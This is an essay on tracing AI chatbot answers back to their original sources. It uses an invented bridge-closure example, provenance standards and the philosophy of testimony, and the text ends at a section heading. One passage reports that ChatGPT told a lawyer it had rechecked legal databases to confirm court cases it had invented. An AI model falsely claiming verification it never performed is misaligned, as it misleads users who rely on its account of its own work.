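# Can users trace an AI answer back to testimony they could check?

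## How a claim travels from a witness to an AI answer

An AI answer is text that a computer program composes in reply to a question. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, produces such answers, as does Google's search engine, which places AI-written summaries called AI Overviews on many of its results pages. These programs describe events using text that people wrote, not firsthand observation, and many of those people were passing on what someone else had written. A reader deciding whether to believe an answer may therefore want to know where the claim began and who passed it on.

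Philosophers study this dependence on other people's word under the heading of testimony. Testimony is a statement, in court or elsewhere, that tells someone something is so and is offered as a reason to believe it. Robin Hill, a computer scientist writing in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, applies the word to any act of telling, spoken or written, and points out that people know their own birthdays because their parents told them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of Gretchen, who knows that the bakery is closed and tells you. If all goes well, you now know it too. Philosophers disagree about most questions beyond this simple case, including whether a program can give testimony.

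Gretchen stands one step away from her listener. Most public facts arrive through more steps than that.

### An invented bridge

In this invented example, an inspector finds a crack in a road bridge, and seven weeks later someone asks an AI system why the bridge is closed.

| Step | Date | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's note | 2 March | A crack 14 centimetres long, give or take half a centimetre, in a steel girder under the eastbound lane |
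| Agency's report | 4 March | The crack's length and position; engineers do not yet know whether it is growing; the agency is closing the eastbound lane until they have repaired the girder |
| Press release | 5 March | The agency is closing part of the bridge after an inspector found a crack |
| Newspaper article | 6 March | "Crack shuts bridge" |
| AI answer | 20 April | "The bridge is closed because of a crack." |

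The original source of a claim is the person, instrument or body that observed, measured or decided what the claim reports. For the crack, that is the inspector. The AI answer also includes the claim that the bridge is closed, and the original source for that is the agency that closed it. The word "because" adds a third claim, about the agency's reason, and only the people who made the decision can vouch for it. So the eight-word sentence has at least two original sources. A reader who traced it to the inspector's notebook would find a record of the crack but nothing about the closure.

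Different things can go wrong at each step. The inspector may misread the gauge, or write 41 for 14. The official who drafts the agency's report has probably never stood under the bridge, and may leave out a detail that the inspector thought important. A report can also make a claim that none of its contributors believed beforehand. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, members of the United Nations Population Commission divided up the research, so the commission's 2002 report could contain a combined claim about three regions that no single member believed, or had grounds to believe, until the report came out. The same can happen at a bridge agency when one person knows the length of the crack, another knows what load the girder carries, and a third decides about the lane. The sentence that combines all this is the agency's claim rather than any one person's.

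To keep the release short, the press officer cuts the margin of error, the open question about growth and the name of the lane. Nothing in the release is false, but a driver heading west can't tell from it whether the road is open.

The newspaper's headline then drops "part of", which makes the claim false. A reporter may also add material, such as a paragraph about an older bridge that collapsed, and readers will connect the two whether or not an engineer would. Because rewriting can also repair a claim, the number of steps alone is a poor guide to how distorted the claim has become. For example, a careful reporter who calls the agency and asks which lane it closed restores the detail that the press officer removed.

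At the last step, the AI answer omits the date. The newspaper described the bridge as it stood on 6 March, but the answer uses the present tense on 20 April, when the agency may have already repaired the girder and reopened the lane. The answer also leaves out the agency, so the reader can't tell who made the claim, which the press release had shown. An AI system can also merge reports about two bridges with similar names.

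### Provenance and chain of custody

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium adopted as a web standard, describes provenance using three basic kinds of thing: entities, such as a document; activities, such as measuring or editing; and agents, who bear some responsibility for what happened. In the bridge case, the report, the release and the article are entities, writing each of them is an activity, and the press officer and the newspaper are agents.

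Two refinements in the model matter for tracing claims. The first concerns derivation, which requires that someone made a thing from an earlier thing, not just that they used the earlier thing during the work. Moreau and Missier would not normally count a painting as derived from a colour that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas. Similarly, an article written entirely from the press release would not normally count as derived from the agency's full report, even if the reporter had that report open on the desk. The second refinement concerns primary sources, which come from someone with direct experience and knowledge of the matter. Moreau and Missier treat "primary source" as a relation between two things, since the same document can be primary for one purpose and not for another. The press release is second-hand on the crack but is the primary source for what the agency told the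 public on 5 March. The practical reason they give for pointing back to primary sources is that it lets other people investigate how reliable the later material is.

Provenance can be as little as a date or "Source: a newspaper". A chain of custody is a more detailed record. The term comes from the handling of physical evidence. A glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, *chain of custody*, describes a process that documents each person who handled the evidence, when they collected or transferred it, and the purpose of each transfer. NIST's forensic lexicon entry, *Chain Of Custody*, describes a chronological record that runs from the point of collection to the item's final return or disposal.

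A chain of custody for physical evidence, such as a bloodstained shirt, exists largely to show that nobody tampered with the evidence. The shirt should leave the laboratory much as it entered, but people who pass on a claim nearly always reword it, often for good reason. The chain of custody of a claim is therefore the record of each person or system that passed it on between its original source and the reader, and of what each did to it. The idea is far older than computers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, professional memorisers in the Islamic tradition handed down reports of the prophet's sayings and doings over many generations, and whether a report was accepted as authentic depended on each link in its chain of testimony.

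Nobody in the bridge example kept such a record, which would have shown that the words "part of" were in the release but not in the headline.

### Two ways of producing the same sentence

An AI system can produce the same sentence, "The bridge is closed because of a crack," by two different routes.

When a model answers from memory, it looks up no documents and uses only its trained parameters, which are large sets of numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) describes the steps. Before anyone asks about the bridge, OpenAI gathers text from the public internet, from organisations it has agreements with, and from users, hired trainers and researchers. It then trains the model to complete sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's first predictions are largely random, but training improves them by adjusting the parameters a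 little at a time over millions of sentences. When a question arrives, the model predicts a likely next word, one after another, until the answer is complete. The choice of words is somewhat random, so the same question can get different answers.

OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of the text they learn from. On that account, if the newspaper article was in the training text, it slightly changed some of the model's numerical parameters, as did everything else the company had collected about bridges, cracks and road closures. The parameters contain no label such as "newspaper, 6 March" that the system could print under its answer. Researchers have methods, known as training-data attribution, that search for the documents behind an output, but these methods look for the sources afterwards rather than retrieving them from a record.

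In this case, the reader usually sees just prose. Sometimes the prose includes a title, an author and a year, which readers can easily mistake for proof that the system looked something up. The system can generate the name of a report by the same word-by-word prediction it uses to write a sentence about a bridge. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists invented quotes and studies, and citations to sources that do not exist, among the errors to expect.

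In the other route, retrieval, the system fetches documents and places them in the model's input before the model writes. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, or the user can turn search on. The system typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers, reviews the results and may then send narrower queries. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step behind AI Overviews, called "query fan-out". If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model generates several related queries at once, such as one about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals. Google's ranking systems retrieve pages from its search index, and the model uses the information in them to write a response with links to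 supporting pages.

Suppose the question about the bridge becomes two queries, one on the closure and one on the inspection. If the search finds the agency's report, that report is the only step between the inspector and the AI system. If it finds the newspaper article, three others have already handled the claim since the inspector, and the system starts from a sentence that is already wrong. Even with a fetched page, the model still writes by prediction from its parameters. It may fill a gap in the page with something it picked up in training, and the link beside the sentence does not show that it did so.

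Retrieval-based answers normally include links. OpenAI says that users can select a citation to open the page or, on a desktop computer, point at it to see a preview, and that a separate list of sources is sometimes available. Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google was moving links right next to the relevant text and adding desktop previews with details such as the website's name or the page's title. These arrangements change often. In August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's "Sources" button had moved into a three-dot menu for some users.

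An answer with a link gives the reader a place to start checking, unlike an answer from memory. But the link leads to the page that the system fetched, which may only be the latest source to repeat the claim. A reader who follows a citation to the newspaper will learn about the inspector only if the newspaper includes that information.

### What a results page leaves to the reader

An ordinary search results page works differently from both. Searching for the bridge's name returns a list of titles and links, each with a short extract, but no answer written by the search engine. The reader opens a result, looks for the relevant lines and interprets them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, describe the contrast in terms of trust: a search engine's links leave trust to rest with the original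 websites, whereas a conversational system writes the answer itself and then selects references to support it.

On a search results page, readers generally open a document to get the answer, so they also see the publisher's name, the date and the surrounding paragraphs. Readers of an AI answer already have the answer before they open the source, so they may see no need for the extra work.

The difference between a list of links and an AI answer is easy to overstate. The short extracts on a results page often answer a simple question without a click, and Google shows AI Overviews on the same page, so many people now see both at once. Opening a page also doesn't protect readers from false claims on it. A reader who clicked on "Crack shuts bridge" in a list of links would come away with the same false belief as a reader of the AI answer, but would have seen the date.

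### Truth, traceability and looking

Whether an AI answer is true, whether anyone could find its source, and whether anyone looks are separate questions, though people who worry about AI answers tend to confuse them. In the bridge example, if the agency had closed the whole bridge because of the crack, an answer from memory could be true but give readers no way to trace it to the agency. A retrieval-based answer could include a working link to the newspaper and still be false, because the westbound lane never closed. An answer could also be true and link directly to the agency's report, even if no reader ever opens the link.

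Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. Better links don't help people who never click them, and people who do click still can't check a claim that has no traceable source. Hearing a true claim is also not necessarily enough to know it. In a second version of the bakery story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gretchen has no idea whether the bakery is closed but says that it is, and she happens to be right. Philosophers dispute whether her listener then knows that the bakery is closed.

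Source inspection means opening or previewing a source, whether or not the reader compares the claim with it. Verification means comparing a claim with evidence that does not depend on the answer being checked. Ouyang and Narechania label hovering over a reference "light inspection" and clicking on it "deep verification". This is a convenient way to sort user actions, but a click alone is not verification. Someone who opens the agency's report, sees an official logo and closes the tab has inspected the source without verifying the claim. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is not verification either if it only produces a second answer from the same memory.

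Checks also vary in strength, depending on how far up the chain the reader goes. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source to see whether it supports the answer, to look at when it was published or updated, and to use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. In the bridge example, comparing the answer with the newspaper article would catch a mistake the AI system had introduced, but not one the newspaper had made. The article's date would show that the news was more than six weeks old. The agency's report would show that only the eastbound lane had closed. To learn whether that lane has since reopened, the reader would need newer information from the agency or a look at the bridge.

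## Whether an AI answer counts as testimony, and what the reader then needs

Few drivers who hear from a neighbour that a bridge is closed would check with the highways agency before taking another road, and most people would consider that reasonable. Whether it is also reasonable to believe an AI system without checking depends on why it is reasonable to believe the neighbour, and on whether the system is similar enough to the neighbour for that reason to apply.

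### Why believe what people say?

Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that nobody can discover a connection between a report and the fact it describes by reasoning alone. People trust witnesses because they have found that witnesses are usually right. He concluded that belief should depend on this past experience. A hundred favourable cases against fifty unfavourable ones leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. Hume also considered testimony suspect when witnesses contradict each other, are few in number, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully.

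On this view, which philosophers call reductionism, a hearer needs independent reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing them, so the authority of testimony reduces to that of observation and inference. C. A. J. Coady, an Australian critic of Hume, objected to the view's reliance on "experience". If the word means what one person has checked, that is far too little to support everything the person believes on the word of others. If it means what humankind as a whole has observed, that might be enough, but each person knows of those observations mostly through testimony, so the argument is circular.

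Elizabeth Fricker, a contemporary British philosopher, defends a more modest reductionism. She holds that a hearer must judge whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the subject, and stay alert for signs of the opposite, but need not show that testimony in general is reliable. On her view, "someone told me so" is not a complete defence of a belief.

To meet Hume's test, a reader of the bridge answer would need to know how often the system's earlier answers about road closures were correct. A delivery driver who has consulted it every morning for a year may know that. Most people have only an impression that it is usually right, based on questions about other things. Fricker's test is even harder to apply, because a hearer can learn something about a person from hesitation or an evasive reply, but an AI system can write in the same even tone whether the bridge is open or shut.

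Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, by contrast, held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. In his view, children believe everything until they encounter lies, and adults who insisted on reasons first would have to give up nearly all they have learned from others. Non-reductionists follow Reid in holding that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless there is reason for doubt. They include Coady and the American philosopher Tyler Burge. Burge argued in 1993 that people may accept what someone presents as true if they understand it, because an intelligible message indicates a rational source, and a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth. Peter Graham notes that Burge prefers "present-as-true" to "assertion" because it is broader, which might seem to allow for a program's output.

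The bridge answer is intelligible and has the form of a plain statement. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (2024), point out that on Burge's principle this alone gives users some warrant for believing a chatbot, even though no rational source produced the sentence. A user who knows that chatbots make things up has a defeater, meaning a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Oddly, the person who knows least about chatbots then has the most justification for believing them. A non-reductionist can accept this, much as a child can be justified in believing a liar. But this warrant doesn't help readers who have heard about the errors, and OpenAI warns its users about them.

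Both camps treat the speaker's word as bearing on whether the claim is true. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, who defend the assurance view, think this misses what telling is. When Gretchen tells you that the bakery is closed, she gives you her guarantee, and you have a complaint against her if you walk there and find it open. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, define the assurance view as holding that the hearer's justification comes from the relationship between the two people, and that the speaker's assurance is not evidence. They also object that people deceive and misunderstand one another, so a defender of the view still has to explain why accepting a guarantee should lead anyone to the truth. In the bridge case, the agency guaranteed its press release and the newspaper guaranteed its headline, but nobody has guaranteed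 the sentence on the reader's screen.

Jennifer Lackey's theory seems more favorable to machines. She imagines a creationist schoolteacher who thinks it her duty to teach the curriculum, and so tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know this, although the teacher does not know it herself because she does not believe it. She concludes that a speaker's statements give a hearer knowledge if they are reliable, whatever the speaker believes. If so, a program's lack of beliefs does not prevent its statements from giving a reader knowledge.

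The parallel is closer for some AI answers than for others. The teacher's statement is reliable because she sticks to a textbook that biologists vouch for. A retrieval-based answer that restates the agency's report is similar, while an answer from memory is more like a lesson taught without the textbook. Lackey herself does not extend her account to devices, since she holds that people acquire testimonial beliefs from persons.

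### Testifier, relay or instrument

Most philosophers who have considered the question deny that an AI system can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this denial. A testifier must intend to tell someone something, must be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust rather than merely rely on. The distinction between trust and reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who observed that a machine can disappoint you but cannot betray you as a person can.

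In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) turn the idea of responsibility into a test for whether an entity can assert things. It passes only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model fresh from its first training on text fails the first condition. A model that developers have further trained for correctness may meet that condition, but it still fails the second, because nothing a user does to it amounts to holding it to account. Few readers would dispute this in the case of the bridge answer. If the lane turns out to be open, the reader can press the thumbs-down button, but the system loses no standing in a community.

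Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach the harsher conclusion that a machine's outputs give nobody a reason to believe anything until some person vouches for them. They build on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing to defend it and to act accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks in and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to leave. The child has not grasped what the words commit a speaker to, and on this account machines can't take on such commitments either.

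The company that runs the system is the natural candidate to vouch for the bridge answer, but OpenAI warns users on its help page to expect invented quotations and studies. Someone could vouch for an AI answer through what Butlin and Viebahn call proxy assertion, in which people use an AI system to assert things on their behalf. If the bridge agency put a chatbot on its own website and announced that its replies were official, the agency would be the speaker, and a driver sent the wrong way would know where to complain. A reader who wants to treat an AI answer as testimony needs an accountable speaker of that kind.

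Some philosophers think the concept of testimony should be broadened to include AI outputs. Freiman gives the example of a car navigation system that announces that road number 31 is closed. The driver comes to believe this, and it seems odd to have no name for this way of forming a belief. Freiman proposes "AI-testimony": a person gains knowledge this way if an AI system generates an output that states the claim, no other human takes a direct part, the person experiences the output much as they would a human's statement, and the claim is true. Read literally, these conditions are too loose, because none of them concerns reliability and a lucky guess could therefore count as knowledge. Freiman assigns intention, blame and trust to the people and institutions behind the system, and leaves for later work how responsibility is divided among them.

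More recent defenders propose simpler accounts. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony outright and argues that "quasi-testimony", a halfway category others had proposed for machine statements, is unnecessary. A Virginia Tech master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends leaving the concept of testimony alone and treating an AI system, when appropriate, as if it were a human testifier. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) criticizes both the testimony and instrument labels and looks for a classification that depends less on the system's properties. Much of this dispute is about words. Whatever the label, a reader still has to find out whether anything supports the bridge answer.

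Alternatively, the testifiers may be the people who wrote the text, with the system passing their words along. Robin Hill, in Communications of the ACM, wonders whether the speaker might be the whole collective of contributors. If so, a user learns from a chatbot's response what many people say on a topic, which is useful to the extent that those people are coherent and diverse. This works well for the boiling point of water, since thousands of writers agree and many had good grounds, but a claim about one bridge on one day may rest on a single newspaper article.

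Relaying testimony also loses information. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a language model inherits the products of testimony without inheriting a speaker's standing. It also predicts that the general patterns of a practice will survive training better than the identity of sources, their exact words, or the defeaters that went with them. In the bridge case, a defeater might be a notice from the agency on 2 April that the lane had reopened. An answer from memory could preserve the general fact that cracks close bridges while losing both the agency's name and the notice. A relay gives the reader the benefit of someone's testimony only if the reader can trace it back to whoever gave it. On this view, the reader therefore needs a route to the source, which retrieval-based answers can supply but answers from memory usually don't.

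The remaining possibility is that an AI system is an instrument. Brandom gives another example, a parrot trained to squawk "that is red" at red things. The parrot isn't describing anything, but anyone who has found it accurate can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. People rely on thermometers in the same way. A thermometer doesn't need beliefs or honesty for people to trust it, because somebody has checked thermometers of that type against known temperatures.

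A thermometer's reading changes when the room warms up, but the AI system's answer about the bridge changes only if somebody writes something and the text reaches the system. Even a system that is working perfectly will keep reporting a closure that ended this morning if no page mentions the reopening. The answer can also have no connection to the actual bridge. A model trained on thousands of stories about closed bridges might write "because of a crack" simply because cracks are a common reason. If that happened to be right, the crack the inspector measured would still have played no part in the answer.

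*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) makes a similar point about chatbots' statements that they are not conscious. The formula for these denials was almost absent from the large body of text the models first learned from, but frequent in the small set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst holds that such statements count as evidence only if they meet conditions of reference and causation, which means roughly that the words must be about the state in question and that the state must have helped cause them. Tracing a denial to the dialogues therefore changes how much weight it deserves.

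*Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (Zhou, 2025) examines chatbot answers under the hearsay rule of the UK's Criminal Justice Act 2003. Under section 129, if a statement is not made by a person but its accuracy depends on information from one, a criminal court may not admit it as evidence of a fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. The section preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set. In effect, courts can presume that a speed gun was properly set, but they need proof that what somebody typed into a computer was accurate before they admit a printout of it. The bridge answer is more like the printout than the speed gun reading.

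To use an AI system as an instrument, a reader needs its track record on the kind of question they are asking. Suppose researchers test a system on 1,000 questions about bridge closures. It answers 99 per cent of the 900 questions about famous bridges correctly, but only 60 per cent of the 100 about small local bridges. Its overall score is about 95 per cent, and a reader who relies on that figure when asking about a local bridge will greatly overestimate the chance that the answer is right.

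Whether an AI answer counts as testimony depends on how it was produced. An answer that closely restates a fetched page and links to it relays that page's testimony. An answer from the model's memory no longer identifies the speakers it drew on, so the most a reader can do is treat it as an instrument's reading and ask how accurate such instruments are. Until a person or institution agrees to take responsibility for what the system produces, calling the system a testifier implies more accountability than the reader will get.

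### Sizing up a source that has no author

People who can't check a claim usually judge its source instead. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus examines five ways people do this on the web and finds that chatbots undermine all five.

The most familiar way to judge testimony is by authority, which means believing established sources and doubting shady ones. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of discourse but not of the world that the discourse is about. One of his examples is the two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the cases existed, it replied that it had checked legal databases again and confirmed them, although it had no way to search those databases.

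Style normally helps a reader judge a source too, because a person who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics. Language models learn to produce the style directly, so their style is not a sign of that knowledge. Checking whether a claim is plausible still helps a reader reject nonsense. ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and the name alone shows that this is wrong. Plausibility is less useful for deciding which claims to accept. We often accept a plausible statement because the speaker sincerely asserted it, and a chatbot gives no reliable signal of whether it is asserting or guessing.

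Calibration means testing a source on what you already know before trusting it on the rest. This is sensible with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where yours does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain the well-known argument from inductive risk well and still get the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis badly wrong, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. Sampling, or believing only what several sources agree on, helps little if the sources are all chatbots. If they include a library or a newspaper, Magnus questions why anyone would consult the chatbot at all.

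These examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which wrote from memory, and some of the argument is now dated too. Magnus's claim that a language model models only discourse was already contestable when he made it. He discusses an experiment in which a model trained only on records of the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and replies that a chatbot's model of a game would be part of its model of everything people say. He thereby concedes that the model of the game can exist, and leaves open how good it can become. Retrieval affects the argument more, because a reader who sees that an answer rests on the bridge agency's website can judge the agency's authority in the usual way and can see whether two independent pages agree. Style and calibration remain poor guides, since a system that fetches a page can still write fluently about things the page doesn't cover.

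Heersmink and colleagues explain why readers may not notice any of this. They distinguish seeing how a system works from seeing through it, as a carpenter using a hammer attends to the nail rather than the hammer. They argue that chatbots are opaque in the first sense and very transparent in the second. Users can't see the training data or the reasons for a particular output, and the simple screen and easy prose give them no cause to wonder about it. In early March 2023, one of the researchers asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1815, almost three centuries after his death. In July it answered 1502. Users had no way to learn why it had been wrong or what had changed, and they could have learned little about the July system from its track record in March.

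The opacity also blocks the methods by which laypeople choose between experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested judging experts by the quality of their arguments, their agreement with other experts, other experts' opinion of them, their past record, and their interests and biases. A system's biases are hard to assess without knowing what it learned from. Experts can vouch for a thermometer's reading by checking that the thermometer works, but nobody understands a large language model well enough to vouch for a particular answer that way. Users can still compare an answer with what they know, or look elsewhere. Heersmink and colleagues want chatbots to cite their sources whenever they present something as true, and accept that this will make conversation less smooth.

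### Does a justified belief need a traceable chain?

Most of what people know would count as unjustified if they had to be able to trace each claim to its original source and check it there. This is a problem for applying such a strict rule to AI answers, though the rule looks attractive if an AI system can't answer for its claims and its record is uncertain.

The American philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that testimony can give people knowledge. One of his examples was a physics paper with ninety-nine authors. None of them had the expertise to carry out the whole experiment, and each relied on colleagues whose work they could not assess. If knowledge requires having the evidence oneself, none of them knew what their own paper reported. Hardwig thought it more sensible to accept that people can know things on the authority of others. Álvarez and Espinosa quote him as saying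 that belief based on testimony is "often epistemically superior" to belief based on direct evidence. For example, a patient who overrules a dermatologist after reading medical journals for an evening has more evidence than before but is probably further from the truth.

Reliabilists object to the rule for a different reason. They hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain why. On this view, a reader doesn't need the chain if the AI has a good enough record, just as a person can know the temperature without knowing who calibrated the thermometer. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) grants that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards for knowledge. But it faults them on internalist standards, which require access to the grounds of a belief, and defends those standards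 as the ones people rely on when they share knowledge. Even Sparrow and Flenady, who deny that machines give reasons, allow that people can rely on a machine without a full account of how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched the machine over time and found it reliable.

So the strict rule is false as it stands. It doesn't follow that an AI answer is as good as the word of Hardwig's physicists, because they work among people who can expose false results. Another laboratory may repeat the measurement, and a physicist who faked the data could lose their career. Hume wrote that people would put no confidence in testimony if human beings were not "sensible to shame, when detected in a falsehood". For full assurance, he wanted witnesses with a reputation to lose, reporting events so public that a lie would be bound to come out. A layperson who believes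 a physicist relies on these checks without carrying them out. Hardwig held that science also depends on the character of scientists, since reviewers and rivals miss a good deal. This further weakens the case for trusting an AI system, which has no character to rely on when such checks fail.

The word "check" can refer to several different demands. One is that the reader did check, and another is that the reader could check if they took the trouble. The weakest is that someone could check, even if the reader never will and wouldn't understand the result.

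Hardwig's argument shows that we can't require the reader to have checked a claim personally, because nobody can do that for more than a small fraction of their beliefs. Nor can we require that the reader be able to check it, if checking means judging the evidence. A driver who had a bridge inspector's notes, photographs and load calculations still couldn't tell whether the girder is safe. But the driver can find out who said that the bridge is closed. Hardwig's cases allow for this simpler kind of checking, since his layperson can't assess the physics but knows that a physicist is the one to believe, and which physicist. When an AI answer has no source attached, the reader doesn't know whose word they are taking, and so can't tell whether it comes from the sort of person whom others keep honest.

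The remaining requirement is that someone could check the statement, and AI answers raise a problem here that newspapers don't. A headline like "Crack shuts bridge" reaches thousands of readers, some of whom cross the bridge every day and one of whom may be the inspector. If it is wrong, somebody will probably notice and complain. An AI system composes its answer for one person, and usually nobody else sees it. The next person to ask may get different words. In principle someone else could check the answer, but in practice only the reader is in a position to do so, and they asked because they didn't know.

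A reader can have good reason to believe an AI answer that nobody has checked in two cases. The answer may trace back to something public, such as the agency's notice, which engineers, reporters and commuters have had the chance to dispute. Or somebody may have tested the system on a large sample of similar questions and published how often it was wrong. The second case is the reliabilist's, and it shows that a belief can be justified without a traceable chain. But it also depends on checking, because a track record exists only if someone compared the answers with the facts without relying on the system itself.

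The remaining requirement is therefore weaker than the strict rule, but still demanding. A reader can be justified in believing an AI answer without checking it or being able to judge the evidence, if people who can judge it are in a position to catch errors of that kind and the reader has some reason to think they do. The higher the stakes, the stronger that reason must be. A commuter who would lose ten minutes to a needless detour can rely on a general impression that the system is right about roads, but a haulier about to send a forty-tonne lorry across needs the agency's notice and needs to know that it is current.

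## What a chain of custody has to show

The haulier wants the agency's own notice rather than a newspaper's account of it. The English philosopher John Locke gave a general reason for this preference in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690). English courts of his day accepted an attested copy of a record as proof, but not a copy of that copy, however credible the people who vouched for it. Locke had never heard anyone object to this rule, and he thought it applied to all testimony. A credible person who vouches for something they know gives good proof, but an equally credible person who only repeats the report gives weaker proof, and each further repetition weakens it again.

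Locke argued that "no probability can rise higher than its first original", against people who trust an opinion more because it is old and many have repeated it. If only one witness saw an event, hundreds of later writers who cite that witness can't make it more certain. They may make it less certain, because any of them may misquote the witness through carelessness, self-interest or misunderstanding.

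Simple arithmetic supports Locke's claims that testimony weakens with repetition and that copies are worthless as evidence, though under conditions he did not state.

### What each link costs

Suppose a claim passes through n reporters, each of whom passes it on faithfully with probability r. If their mistakes are independent, the claim arrives unaltered with probability rⁿ. Four reporters handled the bridge claim after the inspector: the official who wrote the agency's report, the press officer, the newspaper and the AI system. If r was 0.95 for each, the claim would arrive unaltered with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. With ten such reporters, the probability would fall to about 0.60. If the AI system had fetched the agency's report instead of the article, only the official and the AI system would have handled the claim, and the probability would have been about 0.90.

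Independence means that one reporter's error doesn't change the chance of another's. Real mistakes often cluster, because a technical term that confuses the press officer will probably confuse the reporter too. If each of four links gets 5 per cent of claims wrong, 95 per cent of claims arrive intact when every link gets the same ones wrong, and 80 per cent when no claim goes wrong more than once. The 81 per cent that independence gives is therefore close to the worst case.

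The figure is the chance that the claim arrived intact, not that it is true. If the inspector's readings are right 98 per cent of the time, the chance that the claim was both right at the start and unaltered at the end is about 0.80. A garbled claim can also turn out to be true by luck, or a careful reporter can correct it. Real links also vary in reliability. Three links at 0.99 and one at 0.80 give about 0.78, and nearly all the loss comes from the one weak link, which counting the links would not identify.

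Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) treats belief as a kind of vividness that passes from an original impression and fades a little at each step. In the section *Of unphilosophical probability*, he considered a problem this raises for ancient history, which reaches us through an enormous number of steps because every new copy of a book adds one. His theory implied that belief in Julius Caesar would eventually fade away, which he thought contrary to common sense. He replied that the steps are all of one kind. Each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so "after we know one, we know all of them", and the mind follows the chain with little effort.

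This explains why people still believe in Caesar better than it explains why they should. If a chain has a thousand identical links and each holds with probability 0.999, the whole chain holds with a probability of only about 0.37, however easily the mind runs along it. Hume conceded that all history would eventually lose its force if every link were merely probable, but he denied that they are, as UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* points out. A better defence of believing in Caesar is that printing is extremely accurate and that scholars can compare many separate lines of copies.

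Hume's remark about unlike links matters more for AI answers. He thought no belief could survive a long chain whose parts differed and "each requir'd a distinct consideration". The bridge answer has a short chain of this kind. An inspector took measurements, an official summarised them, a press officer cut the summary, a headline writer compressed it, and a language model predicted words. A person cannot infer how often language models make mistakes from how often press officers do, so assessing the chain requires knowing what kind of work was done at each link.

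### Why copies add nothing

An AI answer about the bridge might come with five links instead of one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows when the extra links make the evidence better. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the bridge is closed, then reads a newspaper report that it is. If the newspaper is nine times as likely to report a closure when there is one as when there isn't, the report multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. A report from a second, equally reliable newspaper that found out for itself multiplies them by nine again, to 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent.

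If the other newspaper simply copied the story, it would have printed it whether or not the bridge was closed. Its report multiplies the odds by one, so the reader stays at 90 per cent, as they would after forty more copies.

Many real cases fall in between. The table assumes that each newspaper, working alone, reports 90 per cent of real closures and, when there is no closure, wrongly reports one 10 per cent of the time.

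| What the other newspaper did | Multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the story without checking | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Copied or investigated, with equal chance | about 1.7 | about 15.5 to 1 | 94% |
| Made a phone call, then reprinted 90% of true stories and 30% of false ones | 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Investigated independently | 9 | 81 to 1 | 99% |

The 94 per cent row roughly describes a reader who sees two links and can't tell whether one publisher copied the other. That reader has about a 6 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with about 1 per cent if the two sources were known to be independent. The row with the phone call qualifies Locke's rule, because a publisher who repeats a story adds some evidence if they would probably have dropped a false one.

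Sources can also be independent about one thing and not another. Two newspapers that each rewrote the agency's press release are independent witnesses to what the release contained, since either could have misread it alone. But they are not independent witnesses to the crack, because if the inspector mistook a scratch for a crack, both will report a crack. Their agreement makes a reporter's error less likely, but not an earlier mistake.

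### How courts handle a chain

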